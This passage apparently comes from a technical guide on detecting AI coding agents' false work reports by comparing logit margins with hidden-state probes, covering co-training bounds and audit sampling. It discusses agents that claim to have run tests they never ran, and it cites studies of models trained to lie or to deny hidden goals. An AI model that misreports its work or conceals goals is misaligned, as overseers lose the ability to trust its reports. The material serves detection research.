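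Prompt wording affects the offset much more than the ranking. Villuri and colleagues varied the phrasing, the answer words and the order of the options for five models, which gave 90 combinations with meaningful answer words. Accuracy fell steadily as the offset moved away from zero (rank correlation −0.93) and was at chance beyond about two standard deviations. Adding four worked examples to the prompt moved the 0.6B model's offset from +4.64 to +0.01 and raised its accuracy to 81.9%, but hardly changed its AUC.

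A fitted threshold therefore applies only to the prompt that produced it. When Villuri and colleagues applied a threshold from one phrasing to another, accuracy was 77% to 83% if the two phrasings had similar offsets and 63% to 75% if the offsets differed by two standard deviations. Anyone who uses the margin as a view should fix the prompt's wording first and use it for every session, labelled or not.

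A high AUC may also reflect something other than the intended judgement. A probe on the same model reached an AUC of 0.962 with the premises and still reached 0.817 without them, because many of the invalid conclusions were implausible by themselves. The premises mattered most when the invalid version was a sensible sentence made of the same words with the roles exchanged. In those cases, the AUC was 0.915 with the premises and 0.592 without them. For work reports, the report-only test can be applied to the margin as well as to text classifiers, by deleting the record of the session from the prompt and checking whether the margin still ranks reports nearly as well.

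### Diagnosing a poor output view

Villuri and colleagues use the comparison of margin and probe to diagnose models whose answers are no better than chance, and distinguish three regimes.

| Regime | Margin AUC | Probe AUC | Consequence for co-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | High | High | The margin is a usable view once it has a new threshold |
| Concealed | Near 0.5 | High | The outputs can't supply useful labels, but the hidden states may be sufficient |
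| Undetected | Near 0.5 | Near 0.5 | Neither view is ready, and exchanging labels would spread noise |

In the **miscalibrated** regime, raw answers make poor pseudo-labels. A probe trained on the 0.6B model's answers would have 1,200 examples marked valid and none marked invalid. Selecting the examples with the highest and lowest margins from the same run would give it a useful set of both.

If the label is **concealed**, the probe has to learn from trusted labels instead, because the margin contains almost no information about the label. Changing the threshold won't help either, because the two classes' margins are spread over the same range and no cut-off can separate them.

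The maze task is the clearest example of the **undetected** regime. An ant follows a list of moves on a grid, and the model must say whether a stated final position is right. Every wrong position was the true endpoint of some other path, so the position alone did not reveal the answer. The 0.6B model again answered YES every time. On paths of four to six moves, its margin had an AUC of 0.538, and the probe, even with 1,600 trials, reached only 0.581. The probe's failure doesn't prove that the information is missing, but an experimenter would have no grounds for starting co-training.

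Real cases can fall between the regimes. On paths of only two or three moves, the margin reached 0.587 and the probe reached 0.704, so the model had part of the answer internally that was mostly missing from its output. The gap of about 0.12 is larger than any in the logic task. A probe may add the most when a model can only partly do a task.

The table also leaves out the case where the margin AUC is high and the probe AUC is low. This is quite likely when the probe has only a dozen labels to train on. Co-training can help most in this case, because the margin can provide more labeled examples for training the probe.

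A reversed margin needs separate treatment because moving the threshold can't help. Villuri and colleagues also told their models to answer "B" if the conclusion followed and "A" if it didn't. For the 4B model and one order of the options, the margin's AUC fell to 0.03. The margin therefore ranked almost every pair in the wrong order, so it still contained information about the label. Accuracy stayed near 50% after the usual repair, but changing the margin's sign would raise the AUC to 0.97.

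In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) describe a mechanism that could explain this. They trained probes on the hidden states of two models answering four-way multiple-choice questions, then shuffled the letters attached to the options. Just after the last option, the probes could predict which option the model would choose, but not its letter. They could predict the letter only shortly before the model answered. If a model chooses an option and attaches a symbol to it in separate steps, it can choose the right option and still give the wrong symbol. Their experiments don't show that this caused the reversal in the logic task.

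Meaningless letters are less safe for the margin than for David and Fomin's malicious-prompt probes, which they did not harm. The words YES and NO are a better choice. A few trusted labels will reveal a reversal this strong, and without that check the margin would produce confident pseudo-labels that were nearly all wrong.

### Why other studies find larger gaps

Villuri and colleagues conclude that most so-called hidden knowledge is already present in the output scores. The average gap of 40% in *Inside-Out* seems to contradict this. That study used about 1,700 factual questions, such as who wrote a book or which company made a vehicle, and three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each model produced up to 1,001 answers per question. If the right one wasn't among them, the experimenters added it.

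The measure, K, takes pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer and gives the share in which the correct answer gets the higher score. The output scores were the probability of generating the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and P(True), the probability that the model assigns to "correct" when asked to judge the answer. The internal score came from a linear probe, which beat the best output score for every model and question type, by an average of 14% for Llama and 57% for Gemma.

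These percentages are relative, so they aren't directly comparable with differences in AUC. On the same relative scale, the probe's lead in the logic task was about 9% for the 0.6B model and under 1% for the 8B model, so the two results still differ greatly.

A misplaced threshold can't explain the difference. K compares answers to the same question, so adding a constant to all their scores doesn't change K, and the same is true of AUC. Several other differences between the experiments could matter.

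The prompt in the logic task contains everything needed for the answer, whereas the factual questions require the model to recall something from its training. The model itself produced most of the wrong answers to the factual questions, so they're likely to seem plausible. *Inside-Out* gives the example of the Volvo B58, a bus whose name resembles that of a BMW engine. Gemma gave the correct "Volvo Buses" and the incorrect "BMW Group" the same P(True), 0.980, while the probe ranked every correct answer above every incorrect one.

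K counts a tie as a failure, whereas AUC usually gives it half credit. In the Volvo example, P(True) scored 5 out of 8 pairs, and half credit for the tie would have made it 5.5. Ties are more likely when many probabilities are close to 1, so they may have widened the gap somewhat, but they are unlikely to account for 40%.

P(True) is the probability of the letter "A", which stood for "correct", against "B" for "incorrect". YES and NO might have ranked the answers better, because arbitrary letters made the margin less useful in the logic task.

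The probe was trained on 2,000 labelled questions and P(True) had no training, so the probe could have learned conventions of the dataset, such as how specific an answer must be to count as correct. But the probe in the logic task had the same kind of advantage over an untrained margin and gained little from it, so training alone isn't enough to explain the difference.

In a separate experiment, Villuri and colleagues asked models to write conclusions instead of judging them. Ten simple features of the text, such as its length and whether it was complete, predicted correctness at least as well as hidden states did. Many wrong answers were fragments, which made them easy to spot. *Inside-Out* compares its probe with output probabilities but not with a classifier on the answer's text. Short names can contain fewer such clues, but a text baseline would show how well those clues predict correctness.

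None of this explains why Llama's gap was a quarter of Gemma's on the same kind of questions. One of many possible reasons is that Gemma needed a different prompt, because it doesn't accept system instructions.

*Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (Park, Pyun and Jo, 2025) compares a probe's accuracy with that of the model's own choices on eleven sets of questions. Using the same method throughout, it finds that the gap depends strongly on the task. On TruthfulQA, which is built around common misconceptions, the probe was about 20 points more accurate for both models tested. On the science questions of ARC-Challenge and the medical questions of PubMedQA, the difference was 0.3 points or less, so factual recall by itself doesn't produce a large gap. Attractive wrong answers may be a better explanation, since TruthfulQA and *Inside-Out* both have them.

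Some of the gaps that Park and colleagues measured may still come from an offset, because accuracy, unlike AUC, depends on where the threshold is. On questions about age stereotypes, the probe beat Llama by 29.3 points. For about half of the stereotype questions, the right answer is that the text doesn't settle the matter, but Llama chose that option only 13% to 27% of the time. A constant bias against one option would produce the same pattern. In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a user's request needs outside information, a calculation or an action. The probes got all three right for 92.5% to 94.8% of requests, far above the models' written classifications, but here too, any misplaced threshold would lower the score of the written answers.

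Park and colleagues argue that the gap arises because, in the later layers, the directions that predict the right answer are almost at right angles to those that predict the model's choice. The angle is weaker evidence than it seems, because two directions in a space of thousands of dimensions can be at a large angle to each other and still separate the same examples. In the 4B model of Villuri and colleagues, the direction the model uses for its answer was about 75 degrees from the line between the average valid and average invalid hidden states, yet it separated the two classes as well as the best probe did.

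### Whether the probe adds anything

A probe may predict the label better than one output score only because it has learned to approximate a better output score. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* that probes for correctness mostly track the probability the model gives to each answer. They trained probes on pairs of wrong answers to identify which answer had the higher probability under the model. On ARC-Challenge science questions, such a probe for Qwen2.5-7B picked the correct answer 78% of the time, although it had seen no correct answers in training. Picking the answer whose words had the highest average probability worked 50% of the time.

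In another experiment, Yu and colleagues always labelled the correct answer as positive but selected the training pairs by the model's preference. Probes trained on pairs where the model preferred the correct answer beat the word-probability baseline, while those trained on pairs where it preferred the wrong answer did worse, in all twelve combinations of model and dataset.

This is a serious concern for co-training. If the first pseudo-labels come from the margin, they match the model's preference by construction, so a probe trained on them is likely to learn that preference. The two views would then agree because the probe reproduces the margin, and the model's mistakes would persist through every round.

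The logic task provides some evidence that a probe trained on true labels can do more than copy the model's answers. The 4B model answered 82 trials wrongly, and the probe classified 63.4% of those correctly, where a copy would have got none right. Overall, the probe was right on 95.0% of trials and the model on 93.2%, so the probe corrected about 52 mistakes and made about 30 new ones. The sample is small, but the same count would be useful for work reports, because accuracy on the reports that the model misjudged is a better measure of what the hidden states add than overall accuracy.

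Researchers also disagree about whether knowledge is hidden just because one prompt fails to elicit it. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro supplied 95% to 98% of the facts when given the preceding passage, but they couldn't reliably answer questions about 25% to 33% of the facts without reasoning first. Across the models, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that they could complete in context but not recall directly. Calderon and colleagues suggest that a better prompt may often elicit knowledge that seems available only to a probe.

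The size of the gap for work reports is unknown. As in the logic task, the question can be answered from the prompt, but a confident claim of completion could lead the model to the wrong answer. Villuri and colleagues tested no model above 8 billion parameters, and *Inside-Out* tested none above 9 billion, so neither result can be assumed to hold for a larger model. The experimenter has to measure the gap directly by scoring the margin and the probe on the same held-out repositories. If the 435 checked reports were independent, an AUC near 0.8 would have an uncertainty of about ±0.045, which is precise enough to detect a large gap but not one of 0.008.

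## Testing whether the two views agree where both are confident

After testing each view on trusted labels, an experimenter can compare the two classifiers on all 20,574 coding sessions instead of a few hundred, since this check needs no labels. The results are easy to over-interpret, though, because the classifiers can agree and both be wrong.

### Sorting the unlabelled examples

Each classifier needs two cut-offs. The output classifier labels a report false if the logit margin is above the higher cut-off and accurate if the margin is below the lower one. It assigns no label if the margin falls between them. The probe uses two similar cut-offs on its predicted probability.

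It is safer to set these cut-offs by rank than by raw score, because a high score doesn't always mean high confidence. For the smallest model in the logic task, a margin of 3 was almost exactly the point of greatest doubt. According to *Analysis of Co-training Algorithm with Very Small Training Sets* (Didaci, Fumera and Roli, 2012), each classifier usually picks its most confident examples of each class in proportion to how common the class is. If 37.24% of reports are false and each classifier should label half the sessions, it labels the 18.6% with the highest scores as false and the 31.4% with the lowest scores as accurate.

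The experimenter then counts the sessions on which both classifiers are confident and agree, both are confident and disagree, only one is confident, and neither is confident. The last two groups are counted separately because co-training needs sessions on which only one classifier is confident. Some invented numbers for 10,000 sessions show a typical pattern.

| Share each classifier labels | Both confident, agree | Both confident, disagree | Only one confident | Neither confident | Coverage | Agreement |
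|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8,200 | 1,800 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 82% |
| 80% | 6,120 | 680 | 2,400 | 800 | 68% | 90% |
| 50% | 3,040 | 160 | 3,600 | 3,200 | 32% | 95% |
| 20% | 882 | 18 | 2,200 | 6,900 | 9% | 98% |

Coverage is the share of sessions on which both classifiers are confident, and agreement is the share of those sessions on which their labels match. Stricter cut-offs usually raise agreement and always reduce coverage, so each is hard to interpret without the other. Agreement of 98% is unimpressive if it comes from the easiest 9% of sessions. If agreement stays flat or falls as the cut-offs tighten, either confidence poorly predicts accuracy in at least one view or the two classifiers have different targets.

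A single agreement rate without cut-offs can also miss large differences in confidence. Park and colleagues compared the probabilities that a probe and the model gave to each option in multiple-choice questions. For Qwen2.5-7B, the two picked the same option on 95.9% of social science questions but only 69.6% of a set of algorithmic puzzles. Yet the average divergence between their probabilities was almost the same, at 0.72 and 0.70.

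Some agreement is due to chance. If two classifiers each label a random 90% of reports accurate and 10% false, they agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of them, the figure in the first row of the table. The experimenter can detect this by calculating agreement separately for each label, because one random classifier would mark false only 10% of the reports that the other marks false.

The comparison also requires a probe trained only on trusted labels, since one trained on the margin's pseudo-labels may reproduce the margin.

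### Disagreement as a lower bound on error

On a two-way question, two classifiers disagree exactly when one is right and the other is wrong. Let e₁ and e₂ be their error rates and e₁₂ the share of examples on which both are wrong. Adding e₁ and e₂ counts the shared mistakes twice, and none of them causes a disagreement, so the disagreement rate is

d = e₁ + e₂ − 2e₁₂.

Platanios, Blum and Mitchell (2014), in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, give the same equation in terms of agreement. Since e₁₂ can't be negative, d is at most e₁ + e₂, so the average of the two error rates is at least d/2. If the classifiers disagree on 18% of sessions, their average error is at least 9%, whatever the true labels are. The bound also holds within the sessions where both are confident. In the row where each classifier labels half the sessions, they disagree on 5% of the sessions they both label,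 so their average error there is at least 2.5%.

Low disagreement does not guarantee low error. If both classifiers are wrong on 10% of examples, the observed disagreement rate depends on how much their mistakes overlap.

| Overlap of mistakes | Both wrong | Disagreement | Error among agreed examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| Independent | 1% | 18% | 1.2% |
| Half shared | 5% | 10% | 5.6% |
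| Identical | 10% | 0% | 10% |

The last column is e₁₂ divided by the agreement rate, which for independent mistakes is 0.01 / 0.82, or 1.2%. All four pairs contain equally good classifiers, but the pair that disagrees least has the least accurate agreed labels. An experimenter who prefers views that agree more may therefore get worse pseudo-labels.

The half-shared row resembles the result of training the same kind of neural network twice. Jiang and Baek (2022), in *Assessing generalization of SGD via disagreement*, found that two networks trained on the same data from different random starting points disagreed about as often as each was wrong. Disagreement would then be a good way to estimate error without labels, but there is no reason to expect the errors of a probe and a logit margin to overlap to the same degree.

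*Co-Validation* (Madani, Pennock and Flake, 2004) derives a slightly stronger bound for two classifiers that the same algorithm produces from independent training samples. Their average error is at least (1 − √(1 − 2d))/2, so 18% disagreement implies an error of at least 10%. This bound also falls to zero for an algorithm that always gives the same answer, because its classifiers never disagree. With randomly chosen training examples, estimates based on disagreement were too low on all the paper's datasets. These estimates were more accurate than twofold cross-validation when the training examples were unusually hard, because cross-validation on hard examples exaggerates the error on ordinary ones. Trusted labels drawn only from reports that developers had disputed could likewise exaggerate the error on ordinary reports.

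In the multiple-choice results, the agreement rate was a poor guide to accuracy. Qwen2.5-7B and its probe agreed on 98.5% of questions in both ARC-Challenge, a science test, and a set about religious stereotypes, but the model was right on 90.9% of the science questions and only 79.6% of the stereotype questions. The gap between agreement and accuracy was larger for Llama-3.1-8B. On science and mathematics questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, it agreed with its probe 91.1% of the time but was right only 54.7% of the time. Even if every correct answer was among the agreed ones, at least about 40% of the agreed answers were wrong.

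A third classifier can help, at least in theory. Platanios and colleagues show that three classifiers with independent mistakes, each better than chance, have error rates that the experimenter can calculate exactly from their agreement rates. If a₁₂ is the agreement rate of the first and second classifiers, and so on, then

e₁ = ½ [1 − √((2a₁₂ − 1)(2a₁₃ − 1) / (2a₂₃ − 1))].

For work reports, the third classifier could be trained on the text alone. If each pair of classifiers agrees 82% of the time, the formula gives each classifier an error rate of 10%.

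This estimate is seriously misleading when classifiers share mistakes. Suppose all three classifiers are wrong on 10% of reports, but the margin and the probe are both wrong on 8%, while the text classifier's mistakes are independent of theirs. The margin and the probe then agree 96% of the time, and each agrees with the text classifier 82% of the time. From these rates, the formula estimates an error of only 2% for the margin and the probe and nearly 17% for the text classifier, so the two that share mistakes look more accurate even though all three are equally accurate.

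Platanios and colleagues also have a method for dependent mistakes, which selects the error rates that fit the observed agreement with as little dependence as possible. On two real datasets, their methods' estimates came within a few percentage points of the true accuracy. But assuming as little dependence as possible is a poor default for two views that come from the same run of the same model.

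### A guarantee for classifiers that may abstain

Dasgupta, Littman and McAllester (2001) prove in *PAC Generalization Bounds for Co-training* that, under conditional independence, agreement can be used as a proxy for accuracy when classifiers abstain on some examples.

Take the reports that the margin marks false and on which the probe doesn't abstain. Let x be the share of these that the probe marks accurate, and let s be an allowance for sampling error. The allowance shrinks as the number of such reports grows and increases with the complexity of the two classifiers. Then, with high probability, the probe's error rate on reports that really are false, leaving out those on which it abstains, is at most

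(x + s) / (1 − 2x − 2s).

The same formula applies to accurate reports, and the denominator must be positive for both labels. With s = 2%, the bound is 8.1% when x = 5% but 39% when x = 20%, which is hardly useful.

Conditional independence is essential here. It means that the probe mislabels false reports at the same rate whether or not the margin has marked them false. If the probe often mislabeled false reports, it would do so just as often on those the margin had marked false, and these errors would show up as disagreements. The denominator accounts for accurate reports that the margin wrongly marks false.

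The argument fails if the probe copies the margin, because x is then zero and the bound is close to zero, even if both classifiers are wrong on 10% of reports. Since the model computes its margin from its hidden states, an experimenter can't use this bound to certify pseudo-labels from the two views.

Even with independent views, agreement can establish the labels only up to a swap. Two classifiers that both exchange "false" and "accurate" agree as well as two correct ones. Dasgupta and colleagues therefore need a few trusted labels to determine whether the labels are swapped. The reversed margin in the logic task was such a swap, and a probe trained on it would have agreed with it and been wrong nearly everywhere.

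The theorem also supports judging classifiers only on the examples they label. Suppose one classifier is perfect and the other labels only 1,000 of a million examples, all correctly. If the second classifier had to guess the rest, its accuracy would be about 50.05%, which is indistinguishable from chance in a sample of that size. On the 1,000 examples it labels, the two agree completely, and the theorem can show that the second classifier's error rate there is low.

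### Never confident but wrong

*Co-Training and Expansion* (Balcan, Blum and Yang, 2004) replaces conditional independence with a weaker assumption about the data and a stricter one about the classifiers. A classifier may leave an example unlabeled, but when it confidently marks one positive, it must be right. For instance, if the positive examples fill a rectangle in a two-dimensional plot, a classifier that marks only the smallest rectangle around the known positives will miss some positives but never include a negative.

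The assumption about the data is expansion. Among positive examples, let B be the share on which both classifiers are confident, O the share on which only one is, and N the share on which neither is. The data are ε-expanding if, for every possible pair of confident sets,

O ≥ ε × min(B, N).

If B is 20%, O is 10% and N is 70%, that pair satisfies the condition for any ε up to 0.5. When O is zero and the other two shares are not, neither classifier can provide new labeled examples for the other, so co-training stops making progress. Under both assumptions, Balcan and colleagues prove that repeated rounds of co-training can reach any desired accuracy. This takes more rounds when ε is small or when the classifiers are initially confident on few examples.

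The number of sessions where only one classifier is confident gives a rough idea of expansion. It doesn't test the expansion condition itself, which covers every pair of confident sets and applies only to positive examples.

The counts can disprove the assumption about the classifiers but can't confirm it. When both classifiers are confident and their labels conflict, at least one is wrong about the intended label, so 160 such conflicts in 3,200 sessions clearly show that the assumption is false. Even if there were no conflicts, both classifiers could still be confidently wrong about the same reports.

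Didaci and colleagues experimented on 24 datasets and suggest that co-training can work with a single labelled example per class because each classifier adds only its few most confident labels, which may keep mistakes out. With one type of classifier, co-training improved both views on 14 of the datasets. The explanation is plausible, but they didn't measure how often the confident labels were wrong.

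A few conflicts can do a lot of damage over many rounds. Balcan and colleagues model this with two numbers: c, the share of positives that at least one classifier confidently marks positive, and o, the share of negatives that at least one does. If the views conflict on a fraction η of examples, each round changes the shares roughly as follows, up to a maximum of 1:

c′ = c + εc(1 − c) + η(o′ − o)

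o′ = o + εo(1 − o) + η(c′ − c).

Suppose half the examples are positive, ε is 1 and η is 1%, and the classifiers start by marking 1% of positives and no negatives. Under these equations, accuracy climbs to 93% in the ninth round and falls to 55% by the thirteenth. The first few wrong labels multiply as the right ones did, but later. Accuracy peaks around the point where c + o = 1. Simulations by Balcan and colleagues showed the same rise and fall with conflict rates of 10%, 1% and 0.1%.

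This model is rough because its confident sets only grow, whereas a retrained classifier can drop some earlier mistakes. Still, it's a good reason not to dismiss a 1% rate of confident disagreement.

### Finding the cause of a disagreement

A probe trained on few labels will make mistakes because it hasn't learned enough. To find these, the experimenter can retrain it several times on different random halves of the trusted labels. Disagreements that appear in some runs but not others are probably learning errors. They should become rarer as the probe gets more labels or the cut-offs get stricter, and co-training may reduce them further.

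A shifted threshold produces disagreements that nearly all go the same way. On about half of the logic trials, a good probe would have answered NO and so disagreed with the model that always answered YES. Their rankings of the trials could still match well. If setting the cut-offs by rank removes most of the conflicts, the threshold was the problem.

Conflicts that survive retraining and strict cut-offs may mean that the two classifiers are predicting different things. These conflicts often share a recognisable feature, such as an agent that failed and honestly admitted it. But a classifier that relies on a misleading cue, such as confident wording, can produce equally stable conflicts. To distinguish these causes, a person can judge whether the report is false and whether the work failed in each disputed session. The experimenter then scores both classifiers against both sets of judgements.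 If the margin predicts failed work better than false reports, its labels are unsuitable for training a probe to detect false reports.

Park and colleagues showed that probes can predict two such targets from the same hidden states. They trained a knowledge probe to predict the correct option in multiple-choice questions and a prediction probe to predict the option the model would choose. The prediction probe's accuracy often exceeded 90%. On TruthfulQA, Qwen2.5-7B answered 58.8% of questions correctly and its knowledge probe 80.1%, and the model and the probe agreed on only 61.8%.

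These three figures imply that the probe was right on between 56% and 78% of the disputed questions, and the model on at most 22%. Where they agreed, they were right between 81% and 95% of the time. The agreed answers were therefore much more accurate than the model's answers as a whole, but they left out more than a third of the questions. Llama's results were similar, with 62.1% agreement. Agreement was higher for a larger model, at 76% for Qwen3-14B compared with 60% for Qwen3-4B.

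The labels determined which target each probe learned. If co-training had used the model's own answers as pseudo-labels for the knowledge probe, each round would have made that probe more like the prediction probe. Agreement between the two could then have risen from 62% to over 90% while the knowledge probe's accuracy fell from 80% towards the model's 59%. An experimenter who measured only agreement would have mistaken this for success.

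Trusted labels can also leave the target ambiguous. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) studied a game in which the prompt gives a model a secret bit that it should report truthfully to an ally and flip for a rival. On ally trials, the true bit and the answer the game calls for are always the same, so a probe trained only on those trials may learn either one. On rival trials, a probe that learned the true bit would give the opposite result from one that learned the called-for answer.

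Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B by reinforcement learning until it gave a false answer on every rival trial in the test. A probe trained on ally trials had an average AUC of 0.006 for the true bit on rival trials, so it ranked almost every pair in the order of the model's false answers. A probe trained on both kinds of trial had an AUC of 1.000 on the same hidden states, which shows that they still encoded the true bit. The second probe had about twice as many training examples, but more ally trials could not have resolved the ambiguity in the first probe's labels. The task was also very simple. The prompt stated the true bit, so the probe may have found only a copy of it.

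The ally-trained probes didn't always follow the game's answer. In two other models, which gave rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, similar probes had AUCs of 0.815 and 0.969 for the truth. High accuracy on ally trials didn't predict which target a probe would follow. In Llama-3.1-8B, two probes were perfect on ally trials under one version of the prompt but had AUCs of 0.080 and 0.986 on the same rival trials. One had been trained on that version and the other on a reference prompt.

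For work reports, the trusted labels should therefore include honest reports of failed work and false reports about successful work. If every false report in the training set describes failed work and every accurate one describes success, nobody can tell whether the probe has learned to detect false reports or failed work. Keeping one probe fixed also helps when comparing the agreement rates of several prompts. Across 14 prompts for the Llama model, the AUC ranged from 0.080 to 1.000 when Jayabahu retrained the probe for each prompt, but only from 0.875 to 1.000 with a single fixed probe.

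### Tasks where the views should disagree

A false report may be an honest mistake, so detecting a lie requires comparing what a model states with what it represents as true. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) defines a lie by this comparison. The experimenters first ask a question five times while the model acts as an ordinary helpful assistant. They treat a consistent answer as the model's default belief and discard the question if that answer is wrong. When the model later plays a character, an answer that contradicts the default belief counts as a lie.

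Under this definition, the label depends on how the two views relate. If the model says that the tests passed, the statement is a lie only if the model represents them as having failed. The output alone therefore may not be sufficient, and neither is a probe that predicts only what the model represents as true. If each classifier is perfectly accurate at its own task, they agree on every honest statement and disagree on every lie. Co-training them to agree would remove the disagreements that the experimenter wants to find. In Jayabahu's game, the probe that matched the model's output on rival trials was the one that got the truth wrong.

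*Telling FIBS* (2026) tested probes on eight models with hidden goals that they falsely denied having. One model had its goal only when serving enterprise customers, and a probe separated its false denials to them from its honest answers on other subjects with an AUC of 0.997. The model had no such goal when serving free users, so the same denials were true, but the AUC was still 0.745. Part of the probe's score therefore seems to reflect the subject or wording of the denials rather than lying.

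The outputs were also more informative than the denials alone suggest. Across the eight models, the probe and a baseline that used the models' own self-reports both had a median AUC of 0.91. A conflict between the hidden states and one answer may therefore disappear when the experimenter uses a different output, so the choice of question matters as much for lying as for the logit margin.

Most conflicts between outputs and probes may not involve lying. *Cognitive Dissonance* (2023) examined factual statements on which the two differed and attributed only a small number to deception. Others involved confabulation, where the model makes up an answer, or arose because the two methods did well on different questions. The models in that study are now old, and a model trained to deceive could produce a very different mix. Still, a confident disagreement is at most a reason to check a case. An experimenter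 who labels every such disagreement a lie would train a detector mostly on ordinary errors.

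## Sampling a small labelled audit

Two confident views can agree and both be wrong, so an experimenter has to compare some of their labels with trusted ones. A labelled audit is a small random sample that a careful person labels and that nobody trains on. It should show how accurate each view is, how often the labels are wrong when both views are confident and agree, and which view is usually right when they confidently disagree. With a few hundred labels, an experimenter can estimate some of these quantities well but others very poorly.

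### How many labels an error limit requires

Suppose a person checks n randomly chosen labels and finds no errors. If the true error rate were p, the chance of such a clean sample would be (1 − p)ⁿ. Once that chance is 5% or less, the experimenter can rule out error rates of p or higher with 95% confidence. Solving for n gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p),

rounded up. It takes 59 clean labels to show that the error rate is below 5%, 149 for 2% and 299 for 1%.

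The Clopper-Pearson limit extends this to samples that contain errors. For k errors in n labels, the upper limit is the error rate at which k or fewer errors would occur 5% of the time. With 59 labels, one error raises the limit from 5.0% to 7.8%, and two raise it to 10.3%. To keep the limit at 5.0% despite errors, the experimenter needs a much larger sample.

| Error rate to rule out | Labels needed with 0 errors | With 1 error | With 2 errors |
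|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 2% | 149 | 236 | 313 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

An audit that allows no errors often rejects good labels. If 2% of the labels are wrong, a sample of 59 will be clean only 30% of the time, whereas a sample of 124 with up to two errors allowed will pass 55% of the time. The experimenter has to choose the rule in advance. If they accept a clean sample of 59, but respond to a single error by checking 34 more labels and accepting if those are clean, they will accept labels with a 5% error rate about 7.5% of the time, not 5%.

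These limits are one-sided. Most software prints two-sided 95% intervals, which allow 2.5% at each end, so the upper limit for 59 clean labels appears as 6.1%. The upper end of a two-sided 90% interval is the one-sided 95% limit.

The textbook confidence interval, which adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors from the estimate, is unsuitable for a small audit. If the sample contains no errors, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval has no width. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated many small evaluations and found that even with 100 examples, these 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, computed by repeatedly resampling the data, also did badly.

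Bowyer and colleagues prefer the Wilson interval to Clopper-Pearson, which tends to be wider than necessary. That is reasonable for reporting an accuracy, but a pass-or-fail test needs a limit that keeps its stated confidence level whatever the true error rate is. If an audit of 59 labels finds no errors, the one-sided 95% Wilson upper limit on the error rate is 4.4%. But if the true error rate were 4.5%, an audit of that size would still find no errors 6.6% of the time, which is more than the 5% a 95% limit should allow.

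### A worked audit

The figures in this example are invented. An experimenter has 10,000 transcripts of coding sessions and is looking for a fairly rare kind of false report, in which an agent claims to have run tests it never ran. Both views are confident and agree on 5,700 transcripts, marking 5,400 negative and 300 positive. They confidently disagree on another 300. On the other 4,000, at least one view is not confident. The budget is 300 trusted labels.

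A random sample of 150 agreed transcripts would contain only about 8 positives. Even if all 8 were right, the error rate among agreed positives could be as high as 31%. The experimenter should therefore sample the two predicted classes separately (stratified sampling). If 75 agreed positives are sampled and all are right, the upper limit on that error rate falls to 3.9%. One error would raise it to 6.2%, and two to 8.2%.

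Accounting for the fact that the 75 transcripts are a quarter of all the agreed positives lowers the limit slightly to 3.3%, or 10 wrong labels among the 300. But that limit covers only those 300 transcripts, whereas the 3.9% limit also applies to new transcripts of the same kind.

The two predicted classes can have very different error rates, because a wrong negative label is always a missed false report and a wrong positive label is always an honest report marked as false. Sandoval and Topcu made the same distinction when they trained probes to predict a safety classifier's mistakes. Separate probes for its "safe" and "unsafe" verdicts beat a shared probe in all 60 of their paired comparisons.

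Suppose the experimenter labels 75 transcripts from each of the four groups. To measure overall accuracy, the experimenter also uses a single cut-off to get a prediction from each view on transcripts where it isn't confident.

| Group | Transcripts | Labels | Probe wrong | Margin wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed negative | 5,400 | 75 | 1 | 1 |
| Agreed positive | 300 | 75 | 6 | 6 |
| Confident disagreement | 300 | 75 | 24 | 51 |
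| All others | 4,000 | 75 | 12 | 18 |

Simply adding up the errors would be misleading. The probe is wrong on 43 of the 300 audited transcripts, or 14.3%, but half of those transcripts come from two small groups that make up only 6% of the data. To estimate the error rate for all 10,000, the experimenter multiplies each group's error rate by its share of the transcripts and adds the results:

0.54 × 1/75 + 0.03 × 6/75 + 0.03 × 24/75 + 0.40 × 12/75 = 0.083.

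The probe's estimated accuracy is therefore 91.7%, plus or minus about 3.6 points. The same calculation gives 87.4% for the margin, compared with an unweighted accuracy of 74.7%.

For the agreed labels, the weighted error rate is 1.7%, compared with 4.7% unweighted, but a cautious upper limit on the weighted rate is 7.7%, combining a 97.5% limit for each class. A simple random sample of 150 agreed transcripts with the same underlying error rate would usually contain two or three errors and give an upper limit of 4% to 5%. The equal split therefore provides less information than a simple random sample about the agreed labels as a whole, but far more about the positives.

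The single error among the 75 audited agreed negatives represents an estimated 72 missed false reports (5,400/75). The agreed positives contain about 276 actual false reports, so the views' recall, the share of false reports they catch, is about 79% on agreed transcripts. The unweighted counts would give 69 out of 70, or 99%. But with one error in 75, the number missed could be anywhere from about 4 to 333 at 90% confidence, so recall could be below 50% or close to 100%. This audit can show that the positive labels are fairly reliable, but not how many positives the views miss.

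### Where to spend the labels

The best allocation depends on which question matters most. Neyman allocation gives the most precise estimate of the probe's overall accuracy. It makes each group's share of the labels proportional to its size multiplied by √(e(1 − e)), where e is the group's error rate. In the example, about 190 labels would go to the 4,000 other transcripts, 80 to the agreed negatives, 18 to the disagreements and 11 to the agreed positives. Even if all 11 sampled positives were right, the error rate among all agreed positives could still be 24%, so this would be a poor audit of the pseudo-labels.

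Neyman allocation also requires error rates that nobody knows yet. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, therefore consider it generally infeasible and allocate labels in proportion to group size instead. A small pilot sample is a possible compromise. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, begin with about ten labels for each true class and use the results to allocate the rest.

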